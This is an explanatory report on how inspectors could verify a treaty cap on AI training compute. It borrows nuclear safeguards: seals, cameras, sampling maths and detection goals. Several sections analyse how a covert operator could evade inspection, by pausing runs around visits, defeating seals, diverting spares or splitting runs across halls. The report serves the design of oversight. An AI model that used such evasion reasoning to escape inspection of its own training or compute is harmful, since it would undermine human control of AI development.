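# Seals, cameras and tamper-evident meters between inspections of AI data centers

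## Why visits alone can miss a training run that stops and restarts

An AI data center houses the computers on which companies and governments train and run artificial intelligence models. One proposal for governing AI is an agreement that limits how much computation anyone may spend on training a single model. A national or international body, the inspectorate, would check that the parties comply. The operator is whoever runs the data center, together with the state behind it. Inspectors can visit a data center, count the machines, trace the cables and ask what the machines have been doing. But training a large model takes weeks and can continue after they leave, which is why there is interest in instruments that inspectors install and leave behind. These are seals, cameras, electricity meters and network taps. A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or cabinet but does not prevent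 it. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, or a fingerprint of that traffic, without interrupting it. An unattended sensor is an instrument that records between inspectors' visits.

No treaty currently caps the size of training runs, and no inspectorate has the right to seal a rack of AI servers. Any account of how seals, cameras and meters would work in a server hall therefore describes a design. Its main precedent is nuclear inspection, where such instruments are routine. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of AI progress and global cooperation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed.

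### What a server hall contains

An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for AI arithmetic, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is one operation, and manufacturers rate chips by how many operations they can do per second.

Training produces or improves a model by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring its errors and slightly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. For the largest models, it occupies thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results constantly and so behave like one very large machine. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. A single request needs very little computation compared with a training run, and separate groups of accelerators can serve separate users with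 little traffic between the groups. But the same accelerators can do both jobs, so a hall can switch from inference to training from one day to the next without anyone moving equipment.

An operator can save a copy of a training run's state, called a checkpoint, and restart the run from it later. Operators do this routinely because some hardware always fails during a run that lasts weeks.

The physical layout of a data center determines where instruments can go. A server commonly holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors and memory. A rack, a cabinet about two meters high, holds several servers, and the racks stand in rows with aisles between them. Very fast short links connect the accelerators inside a server. Optical cables run from the racks to network switches, which join the racks into one cluster, and other racks hold the storage. Electricity arrives from the grid at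 high voltage, passes through transformers and backup batteries, and reaches the racks through heavy cables or metal bars. Inspectors can therefore seal doors and cabinets, film aisles, meter power feeds and tap network cables. Some of these instruments are much cheaper to install than others, because a hall has only a handful of doors and main power feeds but thousands of network cables.

### How nuclear inspectors cover the time between visits

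The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, work it calls safeguards. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's basic measure is nuclear material accountancy, in which states report what they hold and inspectors verify the reports with independent measurements. Containment and surveillance, which in practice means seals and cameras, complement accountancy. For example, once an inspector has measured the spent fuel in a storage cask, measuring it again at every visit would be slow and expensive. If the seal on the cask is intact and the camera recorded nobody tampering with it, the old measurement is still valid. Safeguards specialists call this continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that what inspectors verified at the last visit has not changed.

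Seals and cameras can only preserve a count that somebody has already made. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of them. The other 15 had an old form of agreement, written for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the old text suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify anything there. Without a starting inventory or access, the agency now declines to draw a conclusion for these states. A server hall would also need a baseline record, which is the inspectors' verified account of its equipment and wiring at a given date.

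Instruments can also monitor an activity for as long as it lasts. Refueling a light-water reactor can take weeks, and the IAEA records it with cameras and radiation detectors instead of keeping an inspector on site. The instruments either send the data to the agency in real time over a secure link or store it on site until inspectors come to check whether the operator did what it had declared. This is probably the closest nuclear counterpart to monitoring a computer hall, because the refueling lasts some weeks, happens in a known place, and can be checked against a declaration.

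The war in Ukraine has restricted inspectors' access to nuclear facilities, and the IAEA says unattended monitoring, cameras and remote data collection have been vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge there. The storage site at Chornobyl that receives spent fuel from three other Ukrainian power plants relies on unattended monitoring that transmits its data. Across all countries, the agency puts the availability of its digital cameras, measurement systems, unattended monitors and electronic seals above 99.9% for the year to June 2025. It defines availability as one minus the number of failures divided by the number of times it used a system. The figure therefore shows that failures were rare but not how long each one lasted, which is what would matter to the operator of a training run.

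The 2023 counts below come from the IAEA's summary sheet and the 2024 counts from its annual report. The 2025 counts are rounded because they come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a news report on a video that the agency showed in Vienna in November 2026. A dash marks a count missing from the source for that year.

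| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 | over 3,150 | nearly 3,000 |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,367 | more than 1,380 | – |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | – | more than 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | – | nearly 1,400 |
| Facilities sending data remotely | 165 | – | – |
| Commercial satellite images | 1,768 | – | more than 2,800 |

In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field, an average of ten and a half days for each facility or location. The average site therefore had no inspector present for about 97% of the year, though a few sensitive plants get far more inspection time. The regular budget was €162 million, with another €28 million from extra contributions, which together come to about €140,000 per site. The agency can cover so many sites with so little time and money because most nuclear material stays where it is. If a cask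 of spent fuel was full in March and its seal is still intact in October, nothing has been taken out in between. Computers, however, can stop and restart a training run between visits.

### The arithmetic of pausing for a visit

Take a hall with 10,000 accelerators, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the rating of Nvidia's H100, a chip that came out in 2022, for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Accelerators never sustain their rated speed through a long run, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. Assume 40% utilization, which means that the run gets 40% of the rated operations. The hall draws 14 megawatts in all, or 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator once one includes its share of the servers, network and cooling. And suppose the agreement bans any training run above 10²⁵ operations. (The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the same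 figure as the point above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. It bans nothing at that size.)

The hall delivers

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

so the smallest forbidden run takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If inspectors come once every 30 days and announce each visit, the operator can stop the forbidden run for three days around each one. That leaves 27 working days in every 30, so the run takes 30/27 times as long. It finishes in about 32 days, three days longer than it would take without inspections.

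More generally, if a run needs *T* days of work and stops for *d* days out of every *P* days, it takes *T* × *P*/(*P* − *d*) days on average. The table shows how other visiting schedules would affect the 29-day run.

| Run stopped for | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| no days | 29 days |
| 1 day in 30 | 30 days |
| 3 days in 30 | 32 days |
| 7 days in 30 | 38 days |
| 3 days in 10 | 41 days |
| 3 days in 7 | 51 days |

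Even if inspectors visited every week and the operator lost three days each time, the run would take less than twice as long. Doubling its length would require keeping it stopped half the time. Weekly visits would also mean 52 inspections a year at one hall, while the IAEA averaged a little over two verifications per site in 2023. If inspectors did stop all work in the hall each time, the schedule would also place a heavy burden on the operator's legitimate business.

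The example also favors the inspectors more than it seems to. The run needs 29 days and the gap between two pauses is 27 days, so the operator has to stop once. If the hall were about 7% larger, the run would fit inside a single gap and the operator wouldn't need to pause. A hall with 100,000 of the same accelerators would finish the run in under three days.

Surprise visits help, and the IAEA calls improved randomization, along with advanced technologies, key to effective and efficient safeguards. If inspectors arrive at random, once in 30 days on average, an uninterrupted 29-day training run has about a 62% chance of at least one visit. But if the run has stopped by the time they reach the racks, they will see the right number of accelerators, wiring that matches the baseline record, and machines that are idle or doing permitted work. The operator can show them logs, but it wrote those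 logs itself. It can also decline to open its stored files, with good reason, because they may hold customers' data or the company's most valuable asset. More frequent surprise visits would not give inspectors an independent record of what the machines were doing the day before.

### Turning "catch cheating" into numbers

Inspectors have to decide what to detect before they can choose instruments. The IAEA faced this problem long ago. The objective in INFCIRC/153, the standard text for its agreements with states, is timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agency then had to define "significant" and "timely".

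A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a state to make a bomb, allowing for losses in the process. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA also uses it as a unit of account, and listed 235,939 significant quantities in its 2023 summary. The timeliness goals are based on the time a state would need to turn a given material into weapon components. They are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, which a state would have to reprocess first, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these standards in its dealings with states. For example, it reminded Iran of the timeliness goal in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026).

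The agency now applies the same reasoning to whole routes to a bomb. The IAEA says its analysts work out each state's possible "acquisition paths", including the misuse of declared plants, and estimate how long each would take. Paths of two years or less count as near term, those between two and five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. Shorter paths, and paths that involve more sensitive material, get more frequent and more intensive verification. The example hall's path takes 29 days, far less than the two-year limit for near term.

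A detection goal for the hall needs numbers for the size of training run that matters, the acceptable detection delay and the tolerable rate of false alarms.

The counterpart of the nuclear rules' significant quantity, 8 kilograms of plutonium, is 10²⁵ operations. The count has to continue across interruptions, because a run that stops twenty times and resumes from its checkpoints is still one run. The nuclear rules also count cumulatively, since a state can take its 8 kilograms a few grams at a time. The limit on operations has a weaker basis, though. The amount of plutonium a bomb requires depends on physics and changes little, while the computation a dangerous model requires depends on training methods, which keep improving. The parties would have to revise the limit or it would lose its meaning.

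The size also determines how small a diversion the instruments must detect. An operator could keep most of the hall on permitted work and run the forbidden training slowly on the rest. Finishing within a year would take about 790 accelerators, or 8% of the hall, so instruments that reliably detect undeclared work on 8% of the hall would cover every run that finishes in that time. Slower runs need a smaller share, but a model that takes two or three years to train will probably be out of date by the time it is finished.

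The **detection delay** is the time from the start of a forbidden run to the moment the inspectorate learns of it. The nuclear timeliness goals are a poor guide here because they are meant to fit inside the time a state needs to build a weapon after diverting plutonium. With AI, the run itself is the long step, and it produces a file that the operator can copy and use immediately. Inspectors cannot take back the copies. Under the IAEA's strictest goal, one month, the inspectorate would learn of the run about a day after it finished.

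A reasonable time limit for detecting a run in the example hall is 14 days. The run would then be a little under half done, at 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and about 15 days would remain for the inspectorate to check the alarm and send people, and for the other parties to respond. Within the 14 days, the run has to leave a visible trace, the readings have to reach the inspectorate, and somebody has to look at them. If the readings sit in a locked box until the next monthly visit, that wait alone can outlast the run. So the hall has to send its data out, or inspectors have to collect them every week or so. Sending data remotely is optional for a nuclear inspectorate, and only 165 of the IAEA's sites, about 12%, did so in 2023, but it is close to a requirement here. A larger hall would need a proportionally shorter time limit.

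On day 14 the run has used less than half of what the agreement allows, so it has not yet broken the limit, and the operator could say that it meant to stop soon. Early detection only makes sense if the operator also has to tell the inspectorate in advance what computing the hall will do, because an agreement without that duty could punish only finished runs. The computing the operator reports is called declared work. An alarm then means that the hall is doing something large that does not match the declaration, which is a breach whatever the run's final size would have been.

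A false alarm is an alarm raised by permitted work or a fault. Nuclear practice usually holds the chance of one to 5% or less per test, which is bearable when tests are few, but sensors in a server hall record all the time. If the inspectorate ran one test a day at 5%, each hall would produce about 18 false alarms a year. In 2023 the average IAEA verification took 4.6 days in the field. With 100 such halls and one visit of that length per alarm, false alarms alone would take some 8,300 days in the field, well over half of the agency's worldwide effort in 2023. One false alarm per hall per year would take about 460 days, which looks tolerable and requires holding the daily chance to roughly 0.3%. Each alarm is also an accusation of sorts against a state that may have done nothing wrong, and an inspectorate that has investigated a dozen faulty meters will be slower to act on the next alarm.

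The example goal is to detect any run on course to exceed 10²⁵ operations, however many pieces it is split into, within 14 days of its start and with at most one false alarm per hall per year. These figures are illustrative. Different parties might choose others, but a more sensitive test or a faster verdict will generally produce more false alarms.

The nuclear analogy is weakest on accountancy. The IAEA's instruments protect a count that inspectors can repeat. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors can measure the material again, at some expense, and a shortfall of 8 kilograms would still be there to find. A forbidden training run removes nothing from the hall, and no measurement of an accelerator today reveals what it computed last month. Inspectors have to record computation as it happens, because they can't reconstruct it later by counting hardware. Instruments that only support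 the material count in nuclear safeguards would therefore have to provide most of the evidence in a server hall, and a gap in their record would be much harder to repair. An enrichment plant is a better comparison than a store of spent fuel, since its operator could misuse declared machines to make undeclared product, but even an enrichment plant consumes uranium and leaves traces that inspectors can swab from the walls.

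### What kind of cheat to plan for

The design of the instruments also depends on the opponent, assumed here to be an operator that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary, a term Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced in 2007.

This opponent owns the building and the power supply, employs good engineers and has the state's resources behind it. Inspectors should assume it knows how every instrument works and has weeks alone with each of them. It will accept a slower run in return for secrecy, so losing three days in 32 will not deter it. But it has to keep producing a record that looks normal, so it will not openly cut a camera's cable.

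The assumption makes the task easier, because detection does not have to be certain. Say the operator gains *G* if it finishes the run undetected and loses *L* if the inspectorate catches it in time to stop the run, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). A 20% chance of detection is therefore enough to deter an operator whose loss would be four times its gain, but it takes 80% if the gain would be four times the loss. Finding out how far several imperfect instruments together can raise *p* would require testing the whole set.

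The delay matters so much because, if the inspectorate finds out only after the run has finished, the operator incurs the penalty but keeps the model. By the same calculation, the operator then gains by cheating whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the model is worth more than the penalty, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

The covert adversary is a plausible assumption because a state that signs such an agreement presumably wants the other parties to hold back too, and it loses their restraint if it is caught. This is a decent reason to expect caution, but a weaker one in a crisis, or if a government comes to believe that one more model would settle the competition for good. Such a government might send the inspectors away and finish the training run openly. Seals and meters cannot stop that, but they can reveal it on the first day. The other parties would then have up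 to 29 days to react, minus any training time the operator had already completed in secret.

Instruments in a declared hall also cannot monitor an undeclared one. To look for hidden nuclear sites, the IAEA makes visits beyond declared facilities, which it calls complementary access, and analyzes satellite imagery and other information at its headquarters. An AI inspectorate would need similar methods. A 14-megawatt building with its own cooling plant is not easy to conceal, but it is much less conspicuous than a reactor.

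## Recording the hall and sealing it

Inspectors have to make the baseline record on their first visit, and the seals they attach make it hard for the operator to alter the hall without leaving a trace. This part of the work needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the other methods they surveyed would need years of development.

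### The first visit

The example hall has 10,000 accelerators, with eight in each server and four servers in each rack, so it holds 1,250 servers in 313 racks. Before the visit, the operator gives the inspectors a list of every server with its serial numbers and rack position, drawings of the power supply, a map of the network and a floor plan. The inspectors must then check that these documents are correct and complete, and completeness is harder to check.

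Inspectors start with the accelerators. They can count servers by walking the aisles, but they can't see inside closed cases, so they pick servers at random and ask the operator's technicians to open them. A serial number on a label is weak evidence because labels can be moved between machines. Inspectors would also read the number stored in the chip and run a short calculation on it. The calculation reveals whether a machine is slower than declared, but not whether it is faster, because the operator can slow it down during the test. An operator planning a forbidden run would want that hidden capacity, so inspectors have to examine the hardware itself to find it.

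Nuclear inspectors have a sturdier way to recognize an object. The IAEA's 2011 guide *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a laser reader that identifies cylinders of uranium hexafluoride by the fine structure of their surface, which differs between cylinders and survives extreme conditions. The same method might work on a server's circuit board, but someone would first have to show that the pattern stays readable after years of heat and handling.

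The count takes several days, and the operator could move extra machines at night into rows the inspectors have already counted. Adhesive seals on those racks would reveal this. The IAEA uses such seals only for jobs of 24 hours or less, so inspectors would renew them every evening.

Inspectors then check the cables. They follow the electricity from the grid connection through the transformers and backup batteries to the racks, and every branch has to end at something on the operator's list. Racks usually have two independent feeds, so the operator can switch off one at a time without stopping the machines. Inspectors watch which racks lose that feed, which is better evidence than a drawing. The network is harder to check because it has too many cables to trace by hand. At one cable per accelerator, 10,000 run to the first layer of switches, and roughly as many again run between each layer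 and the next. The switches can list which port connects to which, and inspectors can compare that list with the operator's map and follow a random sample of cables themselves.

The record has to include every fiber that leaves the building and where it goes. Scher and Thiergart warn that several collections of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together, so a hall that looks too small for a forbidden run may be doing part of one.

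Inspectors also look for hidden rooms. A laser scanner on a tripod can measure each room to within a few millimeters, and the inside dimensions should add up to the outside ones. But a hidden room could be small, because the 790 accelerators that would finish the forbidden run within a year fit into 25 racks, which need about as much floor as an apartment. They would also draw 1.1 megawatts and give off the same amount as heat, so inspectors probably have a better chance of finding them by following the power cables and cooling pipes than by measuring walls.

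The baseline record contains the identity and position of each machine, the power and network maps, the scans of the building, the stock of spare parts, and the number and reference image of every seal. Both sides sign it and keep a copy, so that neither can later dispute what the inspectors found.

### A record that goes out of date

The IAEA calls its version of this work design information verification. A state fills in a questionnaire on a plant's layout, equipment and flow of material, and inspectors visit the plant to check the answers. They keep going back because plants change. From July 2021 to June 2022, the agency carried out 676 of these verifications alongside 2,262 inspections, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. After the military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, the IAEA asked Iran for updated questionnaires on the affected plants because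 the old ones no longer matched the plants' condition.

A server hall changes much faster than a nuclear plant. Operators replace accelerators every few years and recable more often than that. The agreement would have to require notice before each change, and inspectors would have to verify the larger changes and update the record. Otherwise, the record will be out of date, and operators will be able to attribute any difference inspectors find to routine work.

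Even a perfect record of the hall shows only what it could be used for. Seals can reveal that an operator has added machines, connected groups of machines that the record shows as separate, put spares into use, or gained access to the meters and network taps that record the hall's activity. They cannot detect a forbidden training run on declared accelerators, which is the counterpart of what the IAEA calls misuse, such as making plutonium from undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor. The meters and taps have to detect that run, and they can be trusted only as far as the housings that protect them.

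### How the main seals work

A sealing system consists of a container, a wire or cable that holds it shut, and the seal that joins the ends of the wire. IAEA inspectors examine all three, because someone could cut through the back of the container and leave the seal intact. For some containers, the agency maps the surface with a laser to detect whether someone has cut out a piece and welded it back in.

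The metal cap seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass device the size of a coin. The inspector loops a stranded wire around whatever needs sealing, threads the ends into the base and snaps on the cap, which traps them. The inside of every cap has its own random scratches and smears of solder, and the IAEA keeps an image of them. According to the agency's *Small device big effect*, an inspector checks the seal by examining the wire and the enclosure, cutting the wire and taking everything back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the image. The seal is cheap and quick to attach. But it can be used only once, and inspectors don't get the result until it has been checked in Vienna, which is a drawback when a run must be detected within 14 days.

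Inspectors can check a field-verifiable passive seal (one with no electronics) on the spot, so it doesn't have to be sent away. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and has a unique pattern etched into its surface, which inspectors read with a handheld device. They can attach the seal without tools. The IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal caps with it.

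A fiber-optic seal uses a cable of many thin plastic strands instead of a wire. In the IAEA's version, called COBRA, closing the seal cuts some of the strands at random. When an inspector shines a light into the cable, the uncut strands form a bright pattern, which a camera records at installation and again at each check. A matching pattern means that the seal is the original and has stayed closed. The inspector can leave the seal in place after checking it. The IAEA deploys about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually with a metal cap seal, so that a cheat would have to defeat two different devices.

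An electronic seal also records when someone opened it. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System sends a pulse of light around a fiber loop about eight times a second, and when the light fails to return, it logs the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. In 2011 the agency knew of no way to splice the fiber between two pulses. The loop can be more than a kilometer long. If anyone opens or drills into the housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to sign its log and can no longer sign anything. Inspectors can read the seal remotely, link it to a camera, and connect up to 32 seals in a chain. The main batteries last two years if the site doesn't supply power.

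### Where each seal would go

The choice depends mostly on how often the operator has a good reason to open the thing, and on how much a single undetected opening would be worth to a cheat. This is one reasonable allocation for the example hall:

| Place | Seal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server cabinets | Electronic, with one loop through the front and back doors | Technicians open cabinets for repairs, so inspectors need the time and length of each opening |
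| Cable ducts between groups of machines | Electronic, with a long loop along the duct | Openings should be rare, and a few new cables could join two groups |
| Unused network ports | Field-verifiable, on a plate that covers a whole row of ports | There are too many ports to seal one by one |
| Stored spares | Field-verifiable or fiber-optic, on each crate | A crate stays shut until a technician needs the part |
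| Meter and network tap housings | Fiber-optic and electronic together | Only inspectors should open them, and one altered meter could hide a lot of work |

With 32 seals to a chain, ten chains would cover the 313 cabinets. The cabinets are a bigger problem, because many server racks have removable side panels and large openings for cables and cooling, and some have no doors. A seal on the door would therefore protect very little. The operator would have to install closed cabinets, or the inspectors would have to treat a fenced-off row as the container and seal its gate. Sealing a row is cheaper, but one opening then exposes all the machines in it.

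The ducts matter because some proposals depend on keeping groups of accelerators apart, and laying another cable would undo that separation. Scher and Thiergart, for example, suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough for answering text requests but too slow for joint training.

### How easily people defeat seals

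Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing it again, or replacing it with a copy, without anyone noticing at the next check. Simply cutting it off doesn't count, because a missing seal is itself evidence. For about two decades Roger Johnston led teams that tried to defeat seals, first at Los Alamos and then at Argonne, both US national laboratories. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, gave results for 244 designs, each of which one person attacked using only low-tech methods:

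| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More than half of these designs were in use for critical applications, and 19% had some role in nuclear safeguards. In an earlier Los Alamos paper, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, the team defeated all 79 designs it covered. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported the same result for 198 more.

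Spending more on seals didn't help much. Prices in the 2010 set differed by a factor of 10,000, yet each extra dollar added only about a quarter of a second of resistance on average. High-tech seals did little better than simple ones. People were also poor at spotting tampering. At a symposium in 2006, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packages that a college student had opened and closed again by simple means, and their answers were statistically no better than guesses.

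These figures partly overstate the problem for an inspectorate. They cover a very mixed set of commercial and government seals, predate the field-verifiable seal, and are published as averages that don't show how the IAEA's own designs fared. The IAEA also has an independent body assess each of its seals for weaknesses before relying on it. But the attackers worked alone with cheap tools, and a data center operator has far more skill and time. It makes little difference to such an operator whether an attack takes 43 seconds or a full day, so what matters is whether the next check finds the traces.

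How well a seal reveals tampering depends largely on procedure. Johnston (2005) argues in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that any seal can be defeated, but that there is almost always a simple, inexpensive countermeasure that makes tampering much easier to detect. His "use protocol" covers how the inspectorate buys, ships, stores, fits, inspects and disposes of its seals, keeps records and trains people. In a server hall, inspectors would bring their seals with them and never store any in the operator's building. They would practice on seals that colleagues had tampered with, so that they know what to look for. They would also replace seals on a schedule, even when nothing seems wrong, because leaving a seal in place for years gives an adversary years to plan how to defeat it.

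Johnston's teams also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from the start and erase it when opened. To hide the opening, a cheat would have to restore a secret he never knew, whereas with an ordinary seal he has to remove the evidence that it was opened. The erased keys in the IAEA's electronic seal work in a similar way. By the same reasoning, a remote monitor should send a regular "all is well" message containing a code that only the inspectorate can predict, rather than rely on an alarm, which the operator could block. Johnston and Warner built more than 20 kinds of anti-evidence seal, some with only a few dollars' worth of parts, but they listed battery life, false alarms and control of the secrets as open problems.

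### Newer seals and enclosures

Some researchers are trying to make seals that cannot be copied. They use a physically unclonable function, a measurement that depends on tiny manufacturing differences in a device that even its maker cannot reproduce. Sandia, another US national laboratory, used this principle to build a prototype seal a little larger than a credit card. Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* (2015) reported that the seal's electrical resistance changes if someone tries to lift or slide it. Such a seal is much harder to counterfeit, but inspectors still need a reader they can trust.

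Sandia has also published test results for the Puck, a seal made from a clear plastic disc three centimeters wide and filled with colored beads that turn black when air gets in. White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, built 83 of them for testing. One darkened without any tampering, and four more darkened when the researchers inserted the wire. Pulling the wire out turned the seals black, as intended, and they survived drops from three meters. After three or four months at room temperature, however, the seals had darkened enough for an inspector to suspect tampering, and the researchers traced the fault to the soft plugs that the wire passes through. Four days at 40°C caused no visible damage, but at 55°C the beads darkened. The air behind a row of servers can reach 40°C or more, so a hall full of these seals might produce hundreds of false alarms within months.

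Other researchers want to protect the whole inside of a case instead of its door. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) puts antennas into a metal case and measures how radio waves travel between them. The waves reflect off everything inside, so a foreign object changes the signal, and a few antennas can cover a large, complicated interior. This would suit a server better than a wire around the door, because it also covers the panels and the back. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues report that noise from the surroundings makes the method less reliable, an attacker can manipulate the signals, and regulators restrict the wide band of frequencies it uses. In their experiments, adding a surface with electronically switchable reflections improved sensitivity, robustness and security.

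None of this is ready to install in 313 racks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the design and manufacture of suitable tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems researchers still have to solve. An inspectorate that started work soon would have to use the nuclear seals on ordinary steel cabinets around the machines.

### A hundred repairs a month

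Server cabinets cannot stay shut for long, because computers break. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives a count for a cluster of 16,384 H100 accelerators. During 54 days of training, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the run, and Meta put about 78% of them, or 327, down to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. For the example hall and a month of 30 days, that scales to

327 × (10,000 ÷ 16,384) × (30 ÷ 54) ≈ 110 hardware faults.

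Some of these faults need only a restart, not a repair, and others are in network equipment outside the server cabinets. But Meta counted only faults that stopped the run, so replacing a dead fan or a failed backup power supply would add to the total. A rough estimate is 110 cabinet openings a month, or three to four a day. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, and newer hardware may fail at a different rate.

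The detection goal for the hall allows one false alarm a year. There are about 1,300 legitimate openings a year, so an opening by itself cannot count as an alarm. Inspectors have to match each one to a repair that the operator has reported. If reports are missing for just one opening in a thousand, the resulting false alarms use up the year's allowance.

The most reliable remedy is for an inspector to watch every repair. With 100 such halls and one inspector at each every day, this would take 36,500 days in the field a year, about two and a half times the IAEA's worldwide total for 2023. Doing all repairs on one day a week would cut this to 5,200 days. If each fault disables one server, about 26 servers, or 2% of the hall, would be waiting for repair by the end of the week. This would reduce the operator's computing capacity, but much less than stopping the hall for visits would.

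Alternatively, the operator's technicians could do the repairs alone while an electronic seal logs the opening and a camera films the work, then close the seal again themselves. The IAEA already lets operators or state officials attach its electronic seals, provided that its inspectors verify them before anyone removes them. Repairs would go further, because the technician would also have to open the seal. The closest nuclear parallel is a planned repository in Sweden, where casks of spent fuel would arrive almost daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) says that handling every seal there would be an onerous burden for inspectors, and examines seals that the operator could apply, check and remove with the IAEA's approval.

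A camera can show that a technician replaced a part, but it may not show what the new part was. To help with this, inspectors identify each spare in advance and seal it in a crate, and the technician breaks the seal only when installing the part. The technician then seals the failed part in another crate for inspectors to examine later. As in nuclear material accountancy, the total of installed parts, spares and failed parts must stay the same from visit to visit, apart from deliveries that the operator has announced.

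An operator could divert both the spares and the parts reported as failed. If every repair replaces a whole server, a month's stock of 110 spare servers contains 880 accelerators, enough for the year-long forbidden run. An operator that reported one working accelerator as broken at each repair would collect about 1,300 of them in a year. Inspectors would have to test the failed parts or watch the operator destroy them.

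Sealed spares combined with cameras and electronic seals look like the best compromise for the cabinets, with inspectors coming every week or so to reconcile the count. Ducts and meter housings rarely need opening, so the inspectorate can insist on being present whenever they are opened.

### How many seals to check

Electronic seals can report every day, but somebody has to visit the passive ones, and checking all of them each time may be too slow. Suppose that the operator has tampered with a share *f* of the seals, that a check notices tampering with probability *q*, and that inspectors check *n* seals at random. The chance of finding at least one is

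1 − (1 − *f* × *q*)ⁿ.

If the operator has tampered with 1% of the seals, the formula gives:

| Chance that a check notices tampering | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The formula treats the number of seals as very large. With a thousand or so, the chances are slightly better. The selection has to be truly random, and the operator must not learn it before the inspectors arrive.

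The 78% is probably too optimistic because it assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. An operator that has learned to make good copies of one type of seal will use the same method every time, so the inspectors' reader will recognize either all of the copies or none. If there is an even chance that it can recognize them, 300 checks have only about a 48% chance of finding one. Doubling the number of checks would hardly raise this. A second type of seal on the same door would help more, as would sending some of the seals to a laboratory for a closer look.

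Spreading 300 checks evenly over a month puts only 140 in any 14-day period, which lowers the chance of finding the tampering within that period to 76% if the checks are perfect and 50% if they notice tampering half the time.

The number of seals an operator must break to cheat depends on what it wants to do. Replacing 790 accelerators with faster ones would mean opening at least 25 cabinets, or 8% of the total. Inspectors who checked 36 cabinets at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, if they never missed a broken seal. But random sampling works poorly if the operator needs to open only one duct or meter housing, because inspectors who check 30% of the seals have at most a 30% chance of checking the broken one. Inspectors should check every seal on the ducts and meters at each visit, and sample only where an operator would have to break many seals to cheat.

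## Cameras in the server hall

An electronic seal can log that a cabinet stood open from 10:05 to 10:45, but not whether the technician replaced a fan, added a server or moved a cable. A camera can show some of this and also covers things that are hard to seal, such as racks without doors. Nuclear inspectors often use both. Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA prefers to cover each plausible removal route with two devices that don't share a weakness, for example a seal and a camera.

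### The camera nuclear inspectors use

The IAEA's current cameras belong to its Next Generation Surveillance System, which it planned to introduce from 2012. In August 2025 the agency reported that it had almost finished replacing the older models. It had repeatedly looked for a commercial product but found none it could use without costly changes.

Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes a camera with a 5-megapixel sensor that takes up to one picture a second. The camera signs and encrypts each picture before saving it to a memory card inside the housing. A locked electronics rack elsewhere on the site collects copies and stores them on a second card and a pair of mirrored drives, so the record survives if one device fails. The camera and rack both have backup batteries, and the camera regularly reports its own condition. Inspectors can seal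 the housing. If someone breaks into it, the camera destroys its secret keys, as the electronic seal does.

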